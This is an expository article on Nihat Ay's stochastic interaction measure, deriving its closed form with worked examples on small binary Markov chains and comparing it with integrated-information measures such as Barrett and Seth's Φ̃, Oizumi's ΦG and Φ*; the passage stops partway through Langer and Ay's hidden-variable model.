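# Nihat Ay's stochastic interaction measure and its relation to integrated information

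## Entropy, Markov chains and the whole compared with its parts

Stochastic interaction measures, in bits, how far the joint dynamics of a system depart from the dynamics its parts would have if each ran on its own. The mathematician Nihat Ay defined it in *Information geometry on complexity and stochastic interaction* (2001). It belongs to a family of complexity measures that quantify the old idea that a whole is more than the sum of its parts. Such measures became important to the study of consciousness largely through the neuroscientists Giulio Tononi and Gerald Edelman and their paper *Consciousness and complexity* (1998). According to a 2021 review by Sarasso, Casali and colleagues, also titled *Consciousness and complexity*, their argument started from introspection. Each experience is a single unified scene, but it is also highly specific, one of a huge number that the same person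 could have had. The brain process behind experience should therefore be both integrated and differentiated, and a theory of consciousness needs a way to measure the combination. Tononi's group later arrived, independently of Ay, at a quantity closely related to stochastic interaction, which became an early form of Φ, the number that Tononi's theory links to consciousness.

### Uncertainty and dependence

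The definitions come from information theory and probability, and coins are enough to illustrate them.

Entropy is the average uncertainty about a variable. If X takes the value x with probability p(x), then

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has 1 bit of entropy, a two-headed coin has 0, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.469. (Mathematicians often use natural logarithms instead. Dividing their values by 0.693 gives bits.)

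Conditional entropy is the uncertainty about A that remains, on average, for someone who knows B:

H(A | B) = H(A, B) − H(B)

where H(A, B) is the entropy of the pair. Suppose a clerk records the toss of a fair coin and gets it wrong one time in ten. Anyone who reads the record still has 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the coin.

Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

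I(A; B) = H(A) − H(A | B) = H(A) + H(B) − H(A, B)

The clerk's record carries 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits of information about the coin. Mutual information is zero exactly when the two variables are independent. It is also symmetric, so the coin carries 0.531 bits about the record too, although the influence ran only from the coin to the record.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how badly one probability distribution, q, stands in for another, p:

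D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x) / q(x)]

If p is the fair coin and q the coin that lands heads nine times in ten, the divergence is 0.737 bits. With the roles reversed it is 0.531 bits, so the divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. It is infinite when p is the fair coin and q is a two-headed coin, because q gives zero probability to tails, which has probability one half under p.

### Systems that change over time

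In a Markov chain, the probabilities for the next state X′ depend only on the present state X. The transition kernel P(x′ | x) is the table of those probabilities, with one row for each present state and every row adding up to 1. For example, a bit that keeps its value with probability 0.9 and flips with probability 0.1 has a kernel with the rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). Two bits have four states and need a four-by-four table, and ten bits need a table of 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns.

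A stationary distribution is one that the dynamics leave unchanged:

p(x′) = Σ p(x) P(x′ | x)

The sticky bit's stationary distribution is half and half, since ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.1 = ½. Some chains have many stationary distributions. A bit that never flips keeps any distribution it starts with, so the kernel alone does not determine how often each state occurs. Anyone computing a complexity measure on a Markov chain must therefore also specify how often each state occurs. *Comparing Information-Theoretic Measures of Complexity in Boltzmann Machines* (2017), which Ay co-wrote, assumes a stationary distribution throughout.

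The Kullback-Leibler divergence carries over from distributions to kernels. One compares the two tables row by row and weights each row by how often the system is in that state:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ p(x) Σ P(x′ | x) log₂ [P(x′ | x) / Q(x′ | x)]

where the outer sum runs over present states and the inner one over next states. If Q describes a fair coin, tossed afresh at every step, its divergence from the sticky bit is 0.531 bits in each row and therefore 0.531 bits overall.

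The last tool is the partition, a division of the system into non-overlapping parts that together make up the whole:

X = (X₁, X₂, …, X_m), with every unit in exactly one part

There are four ways to divide a system of three bits, since you can either split off any one bit from the other two or separate all three. There are 115,974 ways to divide a system of ten bits. This growth is a practical problem for any measure that requires searching through partitions.

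### Multi-information and the complexity measure of 1994

To ask how much more a whole is than its parts at a single moment, one can add up the entropies of the parts and subtract the entropy of the whole. The result is the multi-information:

M(X) = Σ H(Xᵢ) − H(X)

If two fair bits are always equal, each has 1 bit of entropy. The pair also has 1 bit, because its only possible states, 00 and 11, are equally likely. The multi-information is therefore 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit.

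Ay's later construction depends on a second way to reach that number, which compares the real pair with two independent fair coins. The independent coins have four equally likely states. The Kullback-Leibler divergence of the real pair from the independent pair is again 1 bit, because each state that occurs in the real pair has probability ½ there and ¼ in the independent pair. In general, multi-information is the divergence of the real distribution from the nearest distribution in which the units are independent. For two units, it is their mutual information.

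*Maximizing Multi-Information*, by Ay and Andreas Knauf, identifies the systems with the highest multi-information. For two bits, the maximum is 1 bit, and only the always-equal pair and the always-opposite pair reach it. For N bits, the maximum is N − 1 bits, and a system reaches it only if the state of any one unit determines the states of all the others. Ten bits in lockstep, for example, have 9 bits of multi-information. Ay and Knauf also proved that interactions between pairs of units are enough to generate all of these maximizing systems, at least as limiting cases. This suggests that multi-information is a poor measure of complexity, because it is highest in systems where every unit does the same thing and pairwise interactions already account for the behavior.

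Tononi, Olaf Sporns and Edelman met this difficulty when studying the brain. In *A measure for brain complexity* (1994) they used multi-information under the name "integration". They wanted to capture both the differences in anatomy and function between local areas of the brain (segregation) and the way these areas work closely together during perception and behaviour. Integration captures only the second property, and it is highest when all the neurons are in lockstep. Widespread stereotyped synchrony is, if anything, a feature of unconscious states. Sarasso and colleagues give seizures and dreamless sleep as examples.

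So they built a further measure, neural complexity, by looking at subsets of every size. Write ⟨M⟩ₖ for the average multi-information of all subsets with k units. In the form that Barnett, Buckley and Bullock give in *A Graph Theoretic Interpretation of Neural Complexity* (2010),

neural complexity = Σ [(k/N) M(X) − ⟨M⟩ₖ], summed over k = 1, …, N − 1

If multi-information grew in proportion to the number of units, a subset with half the units would have half the multi-information of the whole system. Neural complexity adds up how far the actual subsets fall short of this proportional value. It is large when small groups of units are nearly independent but there is strong dependence across the whole system.

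Three fair bits are enough to illustrate how the whole compares with its parts. They can be independent, all equal, or related by a parity rule, under which the third bit is 1 exactly when the first two differ.

| Three fair bits | Entropy of the whole | Multi-information | Neural complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| All equal | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Parity rule | 2 | 1 | 1 |

In the all-equal trio, the whole has 2 bits of multi-information, each pair has 1 and single units have none, so the shortfalls are 2/3 bit for single units and 1/3 bit for pairs. In the parity trio, the whole has 1 bit and the pairs have none, so the shortfalls are 1/3 and 2/3. In *A probabilistic study of neural complexity* (2009), Buzzi and Zambotti single out the parity trio as a simple case of what neural complexity was meant to find, since any two of its units are independent but the three together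 are not. Multi-information ranks the parity trio well below the all-equal trio. Neural complexity gives both 1 bit, which is an improvement, though one might have hoped it would rank the parity trio higher.

*Generalized decomposition of multivariate information* repeats the usual description of neural complexity as an inverted U, low for independent or synchronised units and high in between. This description suits large systems but fails for three bits, which reach their highest possible score in lockstep. Buzzi and Zambotti rescale the measure to compare systems of different sizes. On their scale, N bits in lockstep score (N − 1)/(N + 1), which is always below 1 bit, while their bounds put the highest possible score between N/6 and N/2 bits when N is large. Calling a synchronised system's score "low" therefore means that it is low relative to the maximum for a system of that size.

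Another drawback of averaging over subsets is that a system made of two independent parts can score higher than a fully connected one. Four bits that form two always-equal pairs, with no connection between the pairs, have a neural complexity of 1.67 bits, while four bits that are all equal at all times have 1.5. This happens because most ways of dividing the first system cut through a pair, and the one division that doesn't is averaged with the rest.

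Neural complexity was still useful for studying brain-like networks. In computer simulations of cortex, Tononi, Sporns and Edelman found that it was high when the wiring resembled that of real cortex, with dense connections, strong local groups, patchy links between groups and many two-way connections. Barnett and colleagues found an error in the 1994 calculation for linear networks and moved to a continuous-time model. Two-way connections remain important in their approximation, where expected neural complexity depends first on the number of connections and of reciprocal pairs, and then on the number of triangles of two kinds.

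### What a single moment leaves out

Multi-information and neural complexity depend only on how often each joint state occurs. If the system is stationary, their values stay the same over time and do not depend on the order in which states follow one another.

Three pairs of bits can each have all four states equally likely but change differently over time. In the first pair, both bits keep their values forever. In the second, two new fair coin tosses set the bits at every step. In the third, the bits swap values at every step. Multi-information and neural complexity are zero for all three pairs, even though each bit in the third pair completely determines the other's next value. The mutual information between the second bit's present value and the first bit's next value, I(X₂; X₁′), is 1 bit for the third pair and zero for the other two.

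A positive value is no easier to read. Two bits that are always equal might be copying each other, or they might both be following a third coin somewhere outside the system. The multi-information is 1 bit either way. (Ay's own measure does not escape this second problem, and it is the source of the main objection to it.)

Ay describes the standard approach as "spatial" because it compares a joint distribution with a factorised one and misses the temporal side of interaction. He made the same comparison between transition kernels, replacing independent units with split kernels. In a split kernel, each part's next state depends only on that part's own present state, and the parts move independently. Stochastic interaction is the divergence of the nearest split kernel from the real one. The paper circulated in 2001 as a preprint of the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics in the Sciences, and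 a journal version, *Information Geometry on Complexity and Stochastic Interaction*, appeared in 2015.

### The idea behind Φ

Integrated information theory (IIT) is Tononi's theory that consciousness is integrated information, and Φ is the quantity of it. According to IIT, a system is conscious to the extent that it acts on itself as a whole, with effects that its parts would not have if they were cut off from one another. To calculate Φ, one finds the partition that loses the least information (the minimum information partition) and measures that loss. If two halves of a system have no effect on each other, Φ is zero, however strongly the elements within each half interact, so it is zero for the four bits that were really two pairs. Tononi also wanted Φ to reflect causes, whereas neural complexity reflects only correlations. In the early versions, as Sarasso and colleagues explain, this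 meant perturbing every subset of the system to see how the rest changed, so that the measure covered all the states the system could be in as well as those it happened to visit. Langer and Ay, in *Complexity as causal information integration* (2021), describe complexity measures in this tradition as minimising the Kullback-Leibler divergence between a full system and one without causal connections, which is similar to what Ay had done with split kernels. Tononi and his colleagues have redefined Φ several times since, and different versions can give different results for the same system, so a value of Φ is hard to interpret unless one knows which version produced it.

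## How stochastic interaction is defined and calculated

Ay released his preprint in December 2001. *IEEE Transactions on Information Theory* accepted it subject to minor revision, but the review took unusually long, and by the end of it Ay had concluded that the approach needed more work before it could deal with important aspects of complexity. He held the paper back until later research on integrated information persuaded him that it was useful as it stood. The journal *Entropy* published it nearly unchanged in 2015, with a new preface that compares Ay's approach with that of Tononi's group and discusses the shortcomings of his measure.

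### The nearest split kernel

Under a split kernel, the probability of the next state is a product with one factor for each unit:

Q(x′ | x) = Q₁(x₁′ | x₁) × Q₂(x₂′ | x₂) × … × Q_N(x_N′ | x_N)

Each factor is a small transition table of its own. Two sticky bits that flip independently have a split kernel. Two bits that swap values do not, because the first bit's next value depends on the second. With P for the real kernel, the definition of stochastic interaction is then

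stochastic interaction = min D(P ‖ Q), over all split kernels Q

There are infinitely many split kernels, but a short calculation makes a search unnecessary. The definition of the divergence contains the logarithm of a ratio, which one can write as a difference:

D(P ‖ Q) = −H(X′ | X) − Σ p(x) P(x′ | x) log₂ Q(x′ | x)

where the sum runs over all pairs of present and next states. The first term does not involve Q. In the second, the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, one for each unit, and the one for unit i involves only that unit's present and next states. The rest of the system therefore drops out of that part of the sum.

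Let Pᵢ be the transition table that someone would compile by watching unit i alone. Unit i then contributes H(Xᵢ′ | Xᵢ), the uncertainty that remains for someone using the correct table, plus D(Pᵢ ‖ Qᵢ), the penalty for using Qᵢ instead. Altogether,

D(P ‖ Q) = [Σ H(Xᵢ′ | Xᵢ) − H(X′ | X)] + Σ D(Pᵢ ‖ Qᵢ)

The bracket is the same for every Q. The penalties cannot be negative, and they vanish when each Qᵢ equals Pᵢ. So the nearest split kernel is the product of the units' own tables, and

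stochastic interaction = Σ H(Xᵢ′ | Xᵢ) − H(X′ | X)

Choi, Wang and Wolfer (2024) prove the same result in *Geometry and factorization of multivariate Markov chains with applications to MCMC acceleration*. They call the equation with the penalties a Pythagorean identity because the divergences add up like the squared sides of a right triangle. If every state has positive probability, the nearest split kernel is unique, and the divergence is zero only when the real kernel is itself split. They also show that if P and Q swap roles in the divergence, the product of the units' own tables is not necessarily the nearest split kernel.

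If someone records a long run of a stationary chain and compares its probability under the real kernel with its probability under the nearest split kernel, the evidence against the split kernel grows, on average, by the stochastic interaction at every step. Choi and colleagues apply this to filtering, the task of estimating a system's hidden state from noisy observations. The computation needed per step grows exponentially with the number of units for the exact filter, but only in proportion to that number for a filter that treats the units as independent. In their numerical experiments, they used the distance to the nearest split kernel to measure the error introduced by treating the units as independent.

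### Pairs of bits

If two bits keep their values and their four joint present states are equally likely, each bit's next state is perfectly predictable from its own present state, and the pair's next state from the pair's present state. The closed form therefore gives a stochastic interaction of 0 − 0 = 0 bits.

If the bits swap, the pair is still perfectly predictable, but each bit's next value is the other bit's present value, so each bit alone looks like a fair coin. The stochastic interaction is 1 + 1 − 0 = 2 bits. The definition also gives 2 bits, because the nearest split kernel is a pair of fair coins, which gives each next state probability ¼, while the real kernel gives one of them probability 1, and log₂(1/¼) = 2.

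Any other split kernel gives a larger divergence. For example, two independent bits that each keep their value with probability 0.9 could approximate the swapping pair. When the bits are equal, the swap leaves them unchanged, an outcome with probability 0.81 under this kernel. When they differ, both must change, which has probability 0.01. The divergence is the average of log₂(1/0.81) and log₂(1/0.01), or 3.47 bits. This equals the minimum of 2 bits plus a penalty of 0.737 for each bit, as the Pythagorean identity requires.

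Now suppose each bit copies the other with an independent 10% chance of error. Each bit alone still looks like a fair coin, but someone who knows the whole present state now has 0.469 bits of uncertainty about each bit's next value. The stochastic interaction falls to 2 − 0.938 = 1.062 bits.

| Two bits, all present states equally likely | Uncertainty of each bit given itself, added up | Uncertainty of the pair given the pair | Stochastic interaction |
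|---|---|---|---|
| Keep their values | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fresh coin tosses | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Swap | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Swap with independent errors | 2 | 0.938 | 1.062 |
| Swap with shared errors | 2 | 0.469 | 1.531 |

Multi-information is zero in all five rows. In the last one, a single coin decides whether both copies are wrong or both are right.

The same method works for units with continuous values. If the system is linear and the noise is Gaussian, the entropies depend only on the sizes of the prediction errors. Oizumi, Tsuchiya and Amari (2015), in *A unified framework for information integration based on information geometry*, give the formula for two units:

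stochastic interaction = ½ log₂ (V₁V₂ / |Σ|)

Here V₁ and V₂ are the variances of the errors in predicting each unit from its own present state, and |Σ| is the determinant of the error covariance matrix when predicting both units from the present state of both. For example, if each unit's next value is half the other's present value plus independent noise with variance 1, then each unit has variance 4/3 in the stationary state. A unit's own present value doesn't help predict its next one, so V₁ and V₂ are both 4/3. Since |Σ| is 1, the stochastic interaction is log₂(4/3) ≈ 0.415 bits.

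### Influence between units and dependence among next states

The row with shared errors scores 0.469 bits more than the row with independent errors, although in both cases each bit copies the other equally well. To find where the extra comes from, one can add and subtract the uncertainty about each unit's next state given the whole present state:

stochastic interaction = Σ [H(Xᵢ′ | Xᵢ) − H(Xᵢ′ | X)] + [Σ H(Xᵢ′ | X) − H(X′ | X)]

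Each bracket in the first sum is a transfer entropy, the information that the other units together provide about unit i's next state beyond what unit i's own present state provides. The final bracket is the multi-information of the next states given X. In the swap with shared errors, the transfer entropy from each bit to the other is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits, and the remaining 0.469 bits come from dependence between the errors.

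The word "together" matters in that description because adding up what each unit provides separately can overcount the information. Suppose a unit's next value is 1 exactly when two other units differ, and all present states are equally likely. Each of the two provides 1 bit to someone who already knows the other, and adding these amounts gives 2 bits. Together they provide only 1 bit, which is the amount that enters the sum.

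If each unit updates by its own mechanism with independent noise, the final bracket is zero, and stochastic interaction equals the sum of the transfer entropies, which Ay calls the total information flow in the network. Oizumi and colleagues attribute the two terms to two constraints on a split kernel: the parts do not influence each other across time, and their next states are independent given X. They object to the second constraint, partly because it allows the measure to exceed the mutual information between X and X′.

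The first term has a practical use in working out which units influence which. Cliff, Prokopenko and Fitch (2016), in *Inferring Coupling of Distributed Dynamical Systems via Transfer Entropy*, asked how far a proposed network of influences is from the data, for systems whose internal states an observer cannot see directly. Their answer is the stochastic interaction minus the collective transfer entropy along the network's connections. A network with no connections leaves the whole stochastic interaction unexplained, and connections reduce the remainder by the transfer entropy they carry. Stochastic interaction doesn't depend on which network one proposes, so the best-fitting network is the one with the most transfer entropy. (In practice one also needs a penalty or a statistical test, since extra connections never make the fit worse.)

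In physics, *Unified framework for the entropy production and the stochastic interaction* (Ito, Oizumi and Amari, 2020) links the second term, which it calls stochastic interaction, to the difference between the entropy production of the whole system and the sum of the entropy productions of its two subsystems.

The calculations so far use only one past step, and sometimes that makes a large difference. *Quantifying coupling and causality in dynamic bivariate systems* similarly divides the information shared by two processes into two transfer entropies and an instantaneous term, but it uses the processes' entire pasts. It therefore gives the perfect swap 0 bits instead of 2. A bit that passes to the other unit comes back one step later, so a unit's last two states are enough to predict its next state perfectly. Stochastic interaction is high for the swap because it compares the real system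 with parts whose next states depend only on their own present states.

### Dividing a system into larger parts

So far each part has been a single unit, which can be misleading. Suppose that among four bits, the first and second swap values, and so do the third and fourth. The stochastic interaction is 4 bits, because the whole is predictable and each bit alone looks like a fair coin. But the two pairs do not interact with each other.

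The remedy is to let the parts be larger. For any partition, the formula stays the same, with Xᵢ now standing for the present state of a whole part:

stochastic interaction across a partition = Σ H(part's next state | its own present state) − H(X′ | X)

The stochastic interaction across the partition into the two swapping pairs is 0, because each pair's present state fully determines its next state. A useful comparison is a ring of four bits in which each bit copies the one before it and the first copies the fourth.

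| Partition of four bits | Two swapping pairs | Ring |
|---|---|---|
| Four single bits | 4 | 4 |
| Any one bit, and the other three | 2 | 2 |
| First and second, third and fourth | 0 | 2 |
| First and third, second and fourth | 4 | 4 |
| First and fourth, second and third | 4 | 2 |

When all present states are equally likely, the entries count the copies that cross from one part to another. The two systems have the same score when split into single bits, so a more informative summary has to include other partitions.

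Ay distinguishes two ways to combine the values from different partitions. The first, which he calls the weakest link approach, takes the partition with the lowest value. Tononi's group does this with a normalised measure. The lowest value is 0 for the two pairs and 2 bits for the ring, so this approach separates the two systems. The second averages over levels, as neural complexity does for a single moment. A plain average over the seven ways of cutting four bits in two is 16/7, or about 2.3 bits, for both systems. Other weights could tell them apart, but someone has to choose them. Ay also considers formulas between the minimum and the average, and finds them unnatural for entropies.

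The weakest link approach better fits Ay's informal idea of complexity, which requires the whole to exceed its parts at every level of the system. However, adding one isolated bit to a highly interactive system of a thousand units reduces the minimum to zero.

Finding the minimum requires checking only divisions into two parts, because merging parts never raises the stochastic interaction. Any kernel that splits into the smaller parts also splits into the merged ones. For ten bits, this leaves 511 divisions to check instead of 115,974, but the number roughly doubles with each additional unit. Papers such as *Efficient Algorithms for Searching the Minimum Information Partition in Integrated Information Theory* look for faster methods.

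Leaving units out also lowers the score or leaves it unchanged, by a general inequality that *Information-theoretic coordinate subset and partition selection of multivariate Markov chains* (2025) restates. For example, the two swapping pairs have a stochastic interaction of 4 bits, but an experimenter who records only the first and third bits calculates 0, because those two bits are uniformly random and independent of each other and of their own pasts.

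### Maximising the measure

The closed form suggests that stochastic interaction is high when each unit's next state is hard to predict from its own current state, but the whole system's next state is easy to predict from the whole system's current state. For N binary units the maximum is N bits, since each unit has at most 1 bit of uncertainty and the whole has at least zero. The swap and any ring of two or more units reach this maximum.

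In *Dynamical properties of strongly interacting Markov chains* (2002), Ay and Wennekers studied such systems mathematically and in computer simulations, and found that determinism emerges as interaction becomes strong. In *Temporal Infomax Leads to Almost Deterministic Dynamical Systems* (2003), they found that maximising stochastic interaction made the whole system's dynamics almost deterministic while leaving the activity of single units almost unpredictable. By contrast, multi-information reaches its maximum only when each unit's state determines the states of all the others.

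In later work, Ay and Wennekers made some units follow random processes that served as outside input, and maximised stochastic interaction under that constraint. The systems turned into finite automata, machines that move between a limited number of internal states according to their input. Some were completely deterministic and the others only slightly random. Someone who knew the full present state and the input could predict the next state almost perfectly, but each unit on its own still looked random. Ay and Wennekers relate these results to recordings from multiple electrodes in the brain. If real neural circuits were like this, a recording from a single neuron would look like noise even though the circuit as a whole followed a rule.

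The systems that reach these maxima needn't be complex in any rich sense. A ring of bits only passes values around, and the two separate pairs that swap values also reach the maximum for four bits. Ay acknowledges that, like multi-information, his measure does not capture complexity at every level when it is applied at the level of single units.

Ay's interest in maximisation came from theories of learning. Ralph Linsker had shown that if a layered network maximises the mutual information between its input and output, it develops feature detectors similar to those in the visual systems of cats and monkeys. Linsker called this principle "infomax". In *Locality of Global Stochastic Interaction in Directed Acyclic Networks*, Ay (2002) hypothesised that learning maximises the stochastic interaction of neurons subject to constraints, and studied this hypothesis in networks without loops that receive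 a fixed distribution of inputs.

Ay proved that the units of a network can increase its stochastic interaction without access to a quantity that describes the whole network, which a neuron doesn't have. If every unit increases the information flowing into itself by following the natural gradient (the steepest direction when steps are measured by how much they change the probabilities), the combined changes are also the steepest way to increase the stochastic interaction of the whole. This is plausible because, when units update independently given X, stochastic interaction is a sum with one term for each unit, and for a fixed distribution of present states, each term depends only on that unit's own mechanism. There is also some evidence that maximisation produces a rule resembling spike-timing-dependent plasticity, in which the strength of a connection between neurons changes according to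 the order in which they fire. None of this establishes that brains maximise stochastic interaction, but it removes one reason for thinking that they couldn't.

### When correlated causes hide an effect

The examples so far have mostly used equally likely present states, but the same mechanism can have a very different score under another distribution. Suppose two bits swap values at every step but are always equal, with 00 and 11 each occurring half the time. This distribution is stationary because the swap leaves it unchanged. Each bit still takes its next value entirely from the other, but since the two are equal, each bit's present value fully predicts its next one, and the stochastic interaction is 0 bits. If the bits are equal only 90% of the time, the stochastic interaction is 0.938 bits.

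Ay notes that when a unit's own state contains the same information as the units that influence it, the transfer entropy into it is zero, even if their causal effect is strong, because correlation among the possible causes hides the actual one. He adds that this problem affects transfer entropy generally, as well as other methods that infer causes from whether one variable improves the prediction of another.

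In later papers, Ay and his colleagues combined information theory with Judea Pearl's theory of causation, which defines a variable's effect as what happens when someone sets it from outside. In the example of the two bits that are always equal, someone could set the second bit by tossing a coin. The first bit would then take the coin's value at the next step, revealing the influence that stochastic interaction missed.

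## The objection that it counts shared noise, and the measures proposed instead

Stochastic interaction can miss an influence between parts when their present states are correlated. It can also be positive when no part influences any other, if their next states are correlated. The second problem began to matter in practice when neuroscientists wanted to estimate integrated information from brain recordings, since several recording sites may receive the same input.

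### Two measures for recorded data

In 2011, Adam Barrett and Anil Seth adapted the 2008 version of Φ to recorded data. That version assumes all present states are equally likely, which makes no sense for a voltage, because no probability distribution is uniform over an infinite range. It also requires the full transition kernel, including the rows for states a brain may never enter during the recording. Barrett and Seth used the observed frequencies of states instead.

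As Mediano, Seth and Barrett (2018), in *Measuring Integrated Information*, explain, this produces two measures. Averaged over states, the 2008 quantity has two formulas, one for the information lost by dividing the system and one for the uncertainty gained. They agree when all states are equally likely, but not in general. The first formula gives

whole-minus-sum Φ = I(X; X′) − Σ I(Xᵢ; Xᵢ′)

and the second gives stochastic interaction. Barrett and Seth's Φ̃ is stochastic interaction across the minimum information partition. To find that partition among divisions into two parts, one divides each value by the entropy of the less uncertain part, since the search would otherwise favour cutting off a single unit. Φ̃ is then the undivided value for the winning partition.

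The two measures differ by a familiar quantity. The uncertainty H(Xᵢ′ | Xᵢ) equals H(Xᵢ′) − I(Xᵢ; Xᵢ′), and the same holds for the whole system. Substituting both into the closed form gives

stochastic interaction = whole-minus-sum Φ + multi-information of X′

(Barrett and Seth's formula runs backwards, from the next state to the present one, so its last term is the multi-information of X. The two directions give the same result for stationary data.)

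Tegmark (2016), in *Improved Measures of Integrated Information*, illustrates the difference with two bits that are always equal and never change. The pair carries 1 bit of information about its next state, but so does each bit alone, so whole-minus-sum Φ is 1 − 2 = −1 bit. Stochastic interaction adds the 1 bit of multi-information, which gives 0, as it should for two bits that don't affect each other. Mediano and colleagues suggest that a negative whole-minus-sum Φ indicates redundancy, meaning that the parts carry the same information about the future. This is reasonable, but it makes the number hard to use as an amount of integration.

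So the extra term fixes one problem. Unfortunately, it is positive whenever the next states are correlated, for whatever reason.

### The mutual-information bound

Oizumi and colleagues argue that integrated information should be part of the information that the whole system carries from one moment to the next. Cutting the connections between parts can't destroy more information than there was to begin with, so they require

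0 ≤ integrated information ≤ I(X; X′)

Stochastic interaction can break the upper limit in two ways.

Suppose a fresh coin toss sets two bits to the same value at every step. Knowing the present state doesn't help predict the next, so I(X; X′) is 0. Each bit's next state has 1 bit of uncertainty given its own present state. The pair's next state also has 1 bit, because it can only be 00 or 11. The stochastic interaction is therefore 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit, all of which comes from the shared coin toss.

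Second, suppose each bit's next value is 1 if the present bits differ and 0 if they are equal (the XOR rule), with no noise and all present states equally likely. A bit's present value alone gives no information about its next value, so the stochastic interaction is 1 + 1 − 0 = 2 bits. But the next state is either 00 or 11, so I(X; X′) is only 1 bit. Both next bits carry the same information, namely whether the present bits differ, and stochastic interaction counts it twice.

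Double counting is a second source of excess, and it occurs even when the system is stationary. The XOR example starts with all four states equally likely, which isn't a stationary distribution, because after two steps both bits are 0 and stay there. The value calculated backwards from the same starting point, as in Barrett and Seth's formula, is 1 bit, which is within the limit. However, if each bit independently gets the XOR rule wrong one time in ten, the system has a stationary distribution that includes all four states. Stochastic interaction is then 0.611 bits in both directions, more than the 0.494 bits of mutual information.

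The distinction matters for choosing a remedy. Someone who objects only to shared noise could drop the dependence among next states from the earlier decomposition and keep the sum of the transfer entropies. This gives 0 for the shared coin but still 2 bits for the XOR rule. Oizumi and colleagues in fact use the XOR system to criticise sums of transfer entropies. (Averaging over pairs of units instead of adding gives causal density, which Mediano and colleagues prove never exceeds the mutual information.)

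### What the alternatives cut and keep

Mutual information is also a divergence from a set of simpler kernels, in which the next state doesn't depend on the present state but the next states of different parts can be correlated in any way. Most of these kernels aren't split kernels, so the nearest split kernel may be further from the real kernel than the nearest kernel in this set.

Oizumi and colleagues therefore compare the real system with a larger set. Their geometric integrated information is

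ΦG = min D(P ‖ Q), over all kernels Q in which Q(part's next state | X) = Q(part's next state | its own present state) for every part

ΦG compares the system with a set of kernels that remove influences across time between parts, but keep each part's influence on itself and allow any correlation among the next states. The set contains both the split kernels and the kernels that ignore the present, so ΦG can't exceed either stochastic interaction or I(X; X′). However, ΦG has no general closed form and usually requires a numerical search.

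Amari proposed a different set, and some papers also call the resulting measure ΦG. Its kernels have the form

Q(x′ | x) ∝ g(x′) × h₁(x₁, x₁′) × … × h_N(x_N, x_N′)

Here g can make some combinations of next states more likely than others, but it can't depend on the present state. In *Geometry of Information Integration* (2017), Amari, Tsuchiya and Oizumi compare Amari's set of models with Oizumi's. Amari's set is easier to handle mathematically, but it doesn't fully cut the influences between parts. The first unit can still influence the second unit's next state indirectly, because it influences its own next state and g makes the two next states depend on each other. In linear Gaussian systems, the nearest model in Amari's set generally still has direct coefficients from one unit to the other. The three researchers therefore prefer Oizumi's version.

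Another measure, Φ*, keeps the nearest split kernel but asks a different question about it. Oizumi, Amari and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Integrated Information from the Decoding Perspective*, consider someone who sees the next state and tries to work out the present one. With the real kernel, this person can recover I(X; X′) bits. With the split kernel, which is the wrong model if the parts interact, they recover a smaller amount, I*. The loss is

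Φ* = I(X; X′) − I*

The decoder may raise the split kernel's probabilities to a common power, which sharpens or flattens them, and I* is the best result over all powers. I* lies between 0 and I(X; X′), so Φ* does too. Finding the best power is much easier than searching for the nearest kernel in ΦG's set.

The measures can be compared on four pairs of bits. In the last two rows, all present states are equally likely.

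| Two bits | I(X; X′) | Whole-minus-sum Φ | Stochastic interaction | Φ* | ΦG, Oizumi's set | ΦG, Amari's set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always equal, never change | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both follow one fresh coin | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both follow the XOR rule | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Swap values | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The surprising row is the swap, where Oizumi's version of ΦG gives only 1 bit even though nothing is noisy and each bit depends entirely on the other. The reason is that Oizumi's set contains a system that partly imitates the swap. In this system, a coin is tossed at every step, and both bits keep their values if it lands heads and flip if it lands tails. Neither bit affects the other, so the system belongs to the set. If the present bits are equal, keeping them gives the same result as a swap, and if they differ, flipping them does. The imitation is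 therefore right half the time from every present state, and its divergence from the real swap is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Amari's set doesn't contain this imitation, because the correlation between the next bits changes with the present state, which that set doesn't allow. The nearest kernel in Amari's set is again the pair of fair coins, at 2 bits.

### Whether the bound is right

Tegmark considers it debatable whether shared noise should count as integration, since no information flows between the parts, but information flowing into both of them links them together. He is not entirely comfortable with counting it, and calls the 1-bit score that stochastic interaction gives two perfectly correlated bits "arguably undesirable" when the bits take a fresh random value at each time. He nevertheless keeps stochastic interaction among the seven most attractive measures from a classification with 420 nominal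 combinations. He also points out that, for two parts, it is at most the mutual information between their histories, where a part's history is its present and next state together.

Whether shared input should count depends on what the measure is for. If it is meant to show how badly independent parts would reproduce the system's behaviour, stochastic interaction is right to include shared input, because independent parts would not produce matching coin tosses. But shared input should not count in a measure of how much the parts affect each other, which is what IIT requires. *Integrated Information in Discrete Dynamical Systems*, which introduced the 2008 version of Φ, explicitly assigns no integrated information to a system that enters its state through outside noise.

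Maxinder Kanwal, Joshua Grochow and Ay give a more fundamental reply in *Comparing Information-Theoretic Measures of Complexity in Boltzmann Machines*. They studied networks in which every node updates independently once the present state is known. These networks have no outside influence to remove, so a correction for outside influence should leave stochastic interaction unchanged. But ΦG, for which they used Amari's set, is generally lower than stochastic interaction. The free correlation among next states, which is meant to absorb outside noise, also absorbs some of the nodes' influence on one another.

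The same free correlation appears in the kernels that define I(X; X′). Kanwal and colleagues therefore question whether mutual information measures the total influence inside a system, and whether it should be an upper limit. The XOR example supports them. It has two influences, since each bit's next value depends on the other's present value, but only 1 bit of distinct information about the next state. The upper limit follows from counting distinct information, and anyone defending it needs to explain why that is the right thing to count.

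Langer and Ay tried to represent the outside influence explicitly. Oizumi's set has no representation as a graph of variables and connections, which makes it hard to interpret. They add a hidden variable W, independent of the present state, that can affect the next states of all parts:

Q(x′ | x) = Σ p(w) × Q₁(x₁′ | x₁, w) × … × Q_N(x_N′ | x_N, w)

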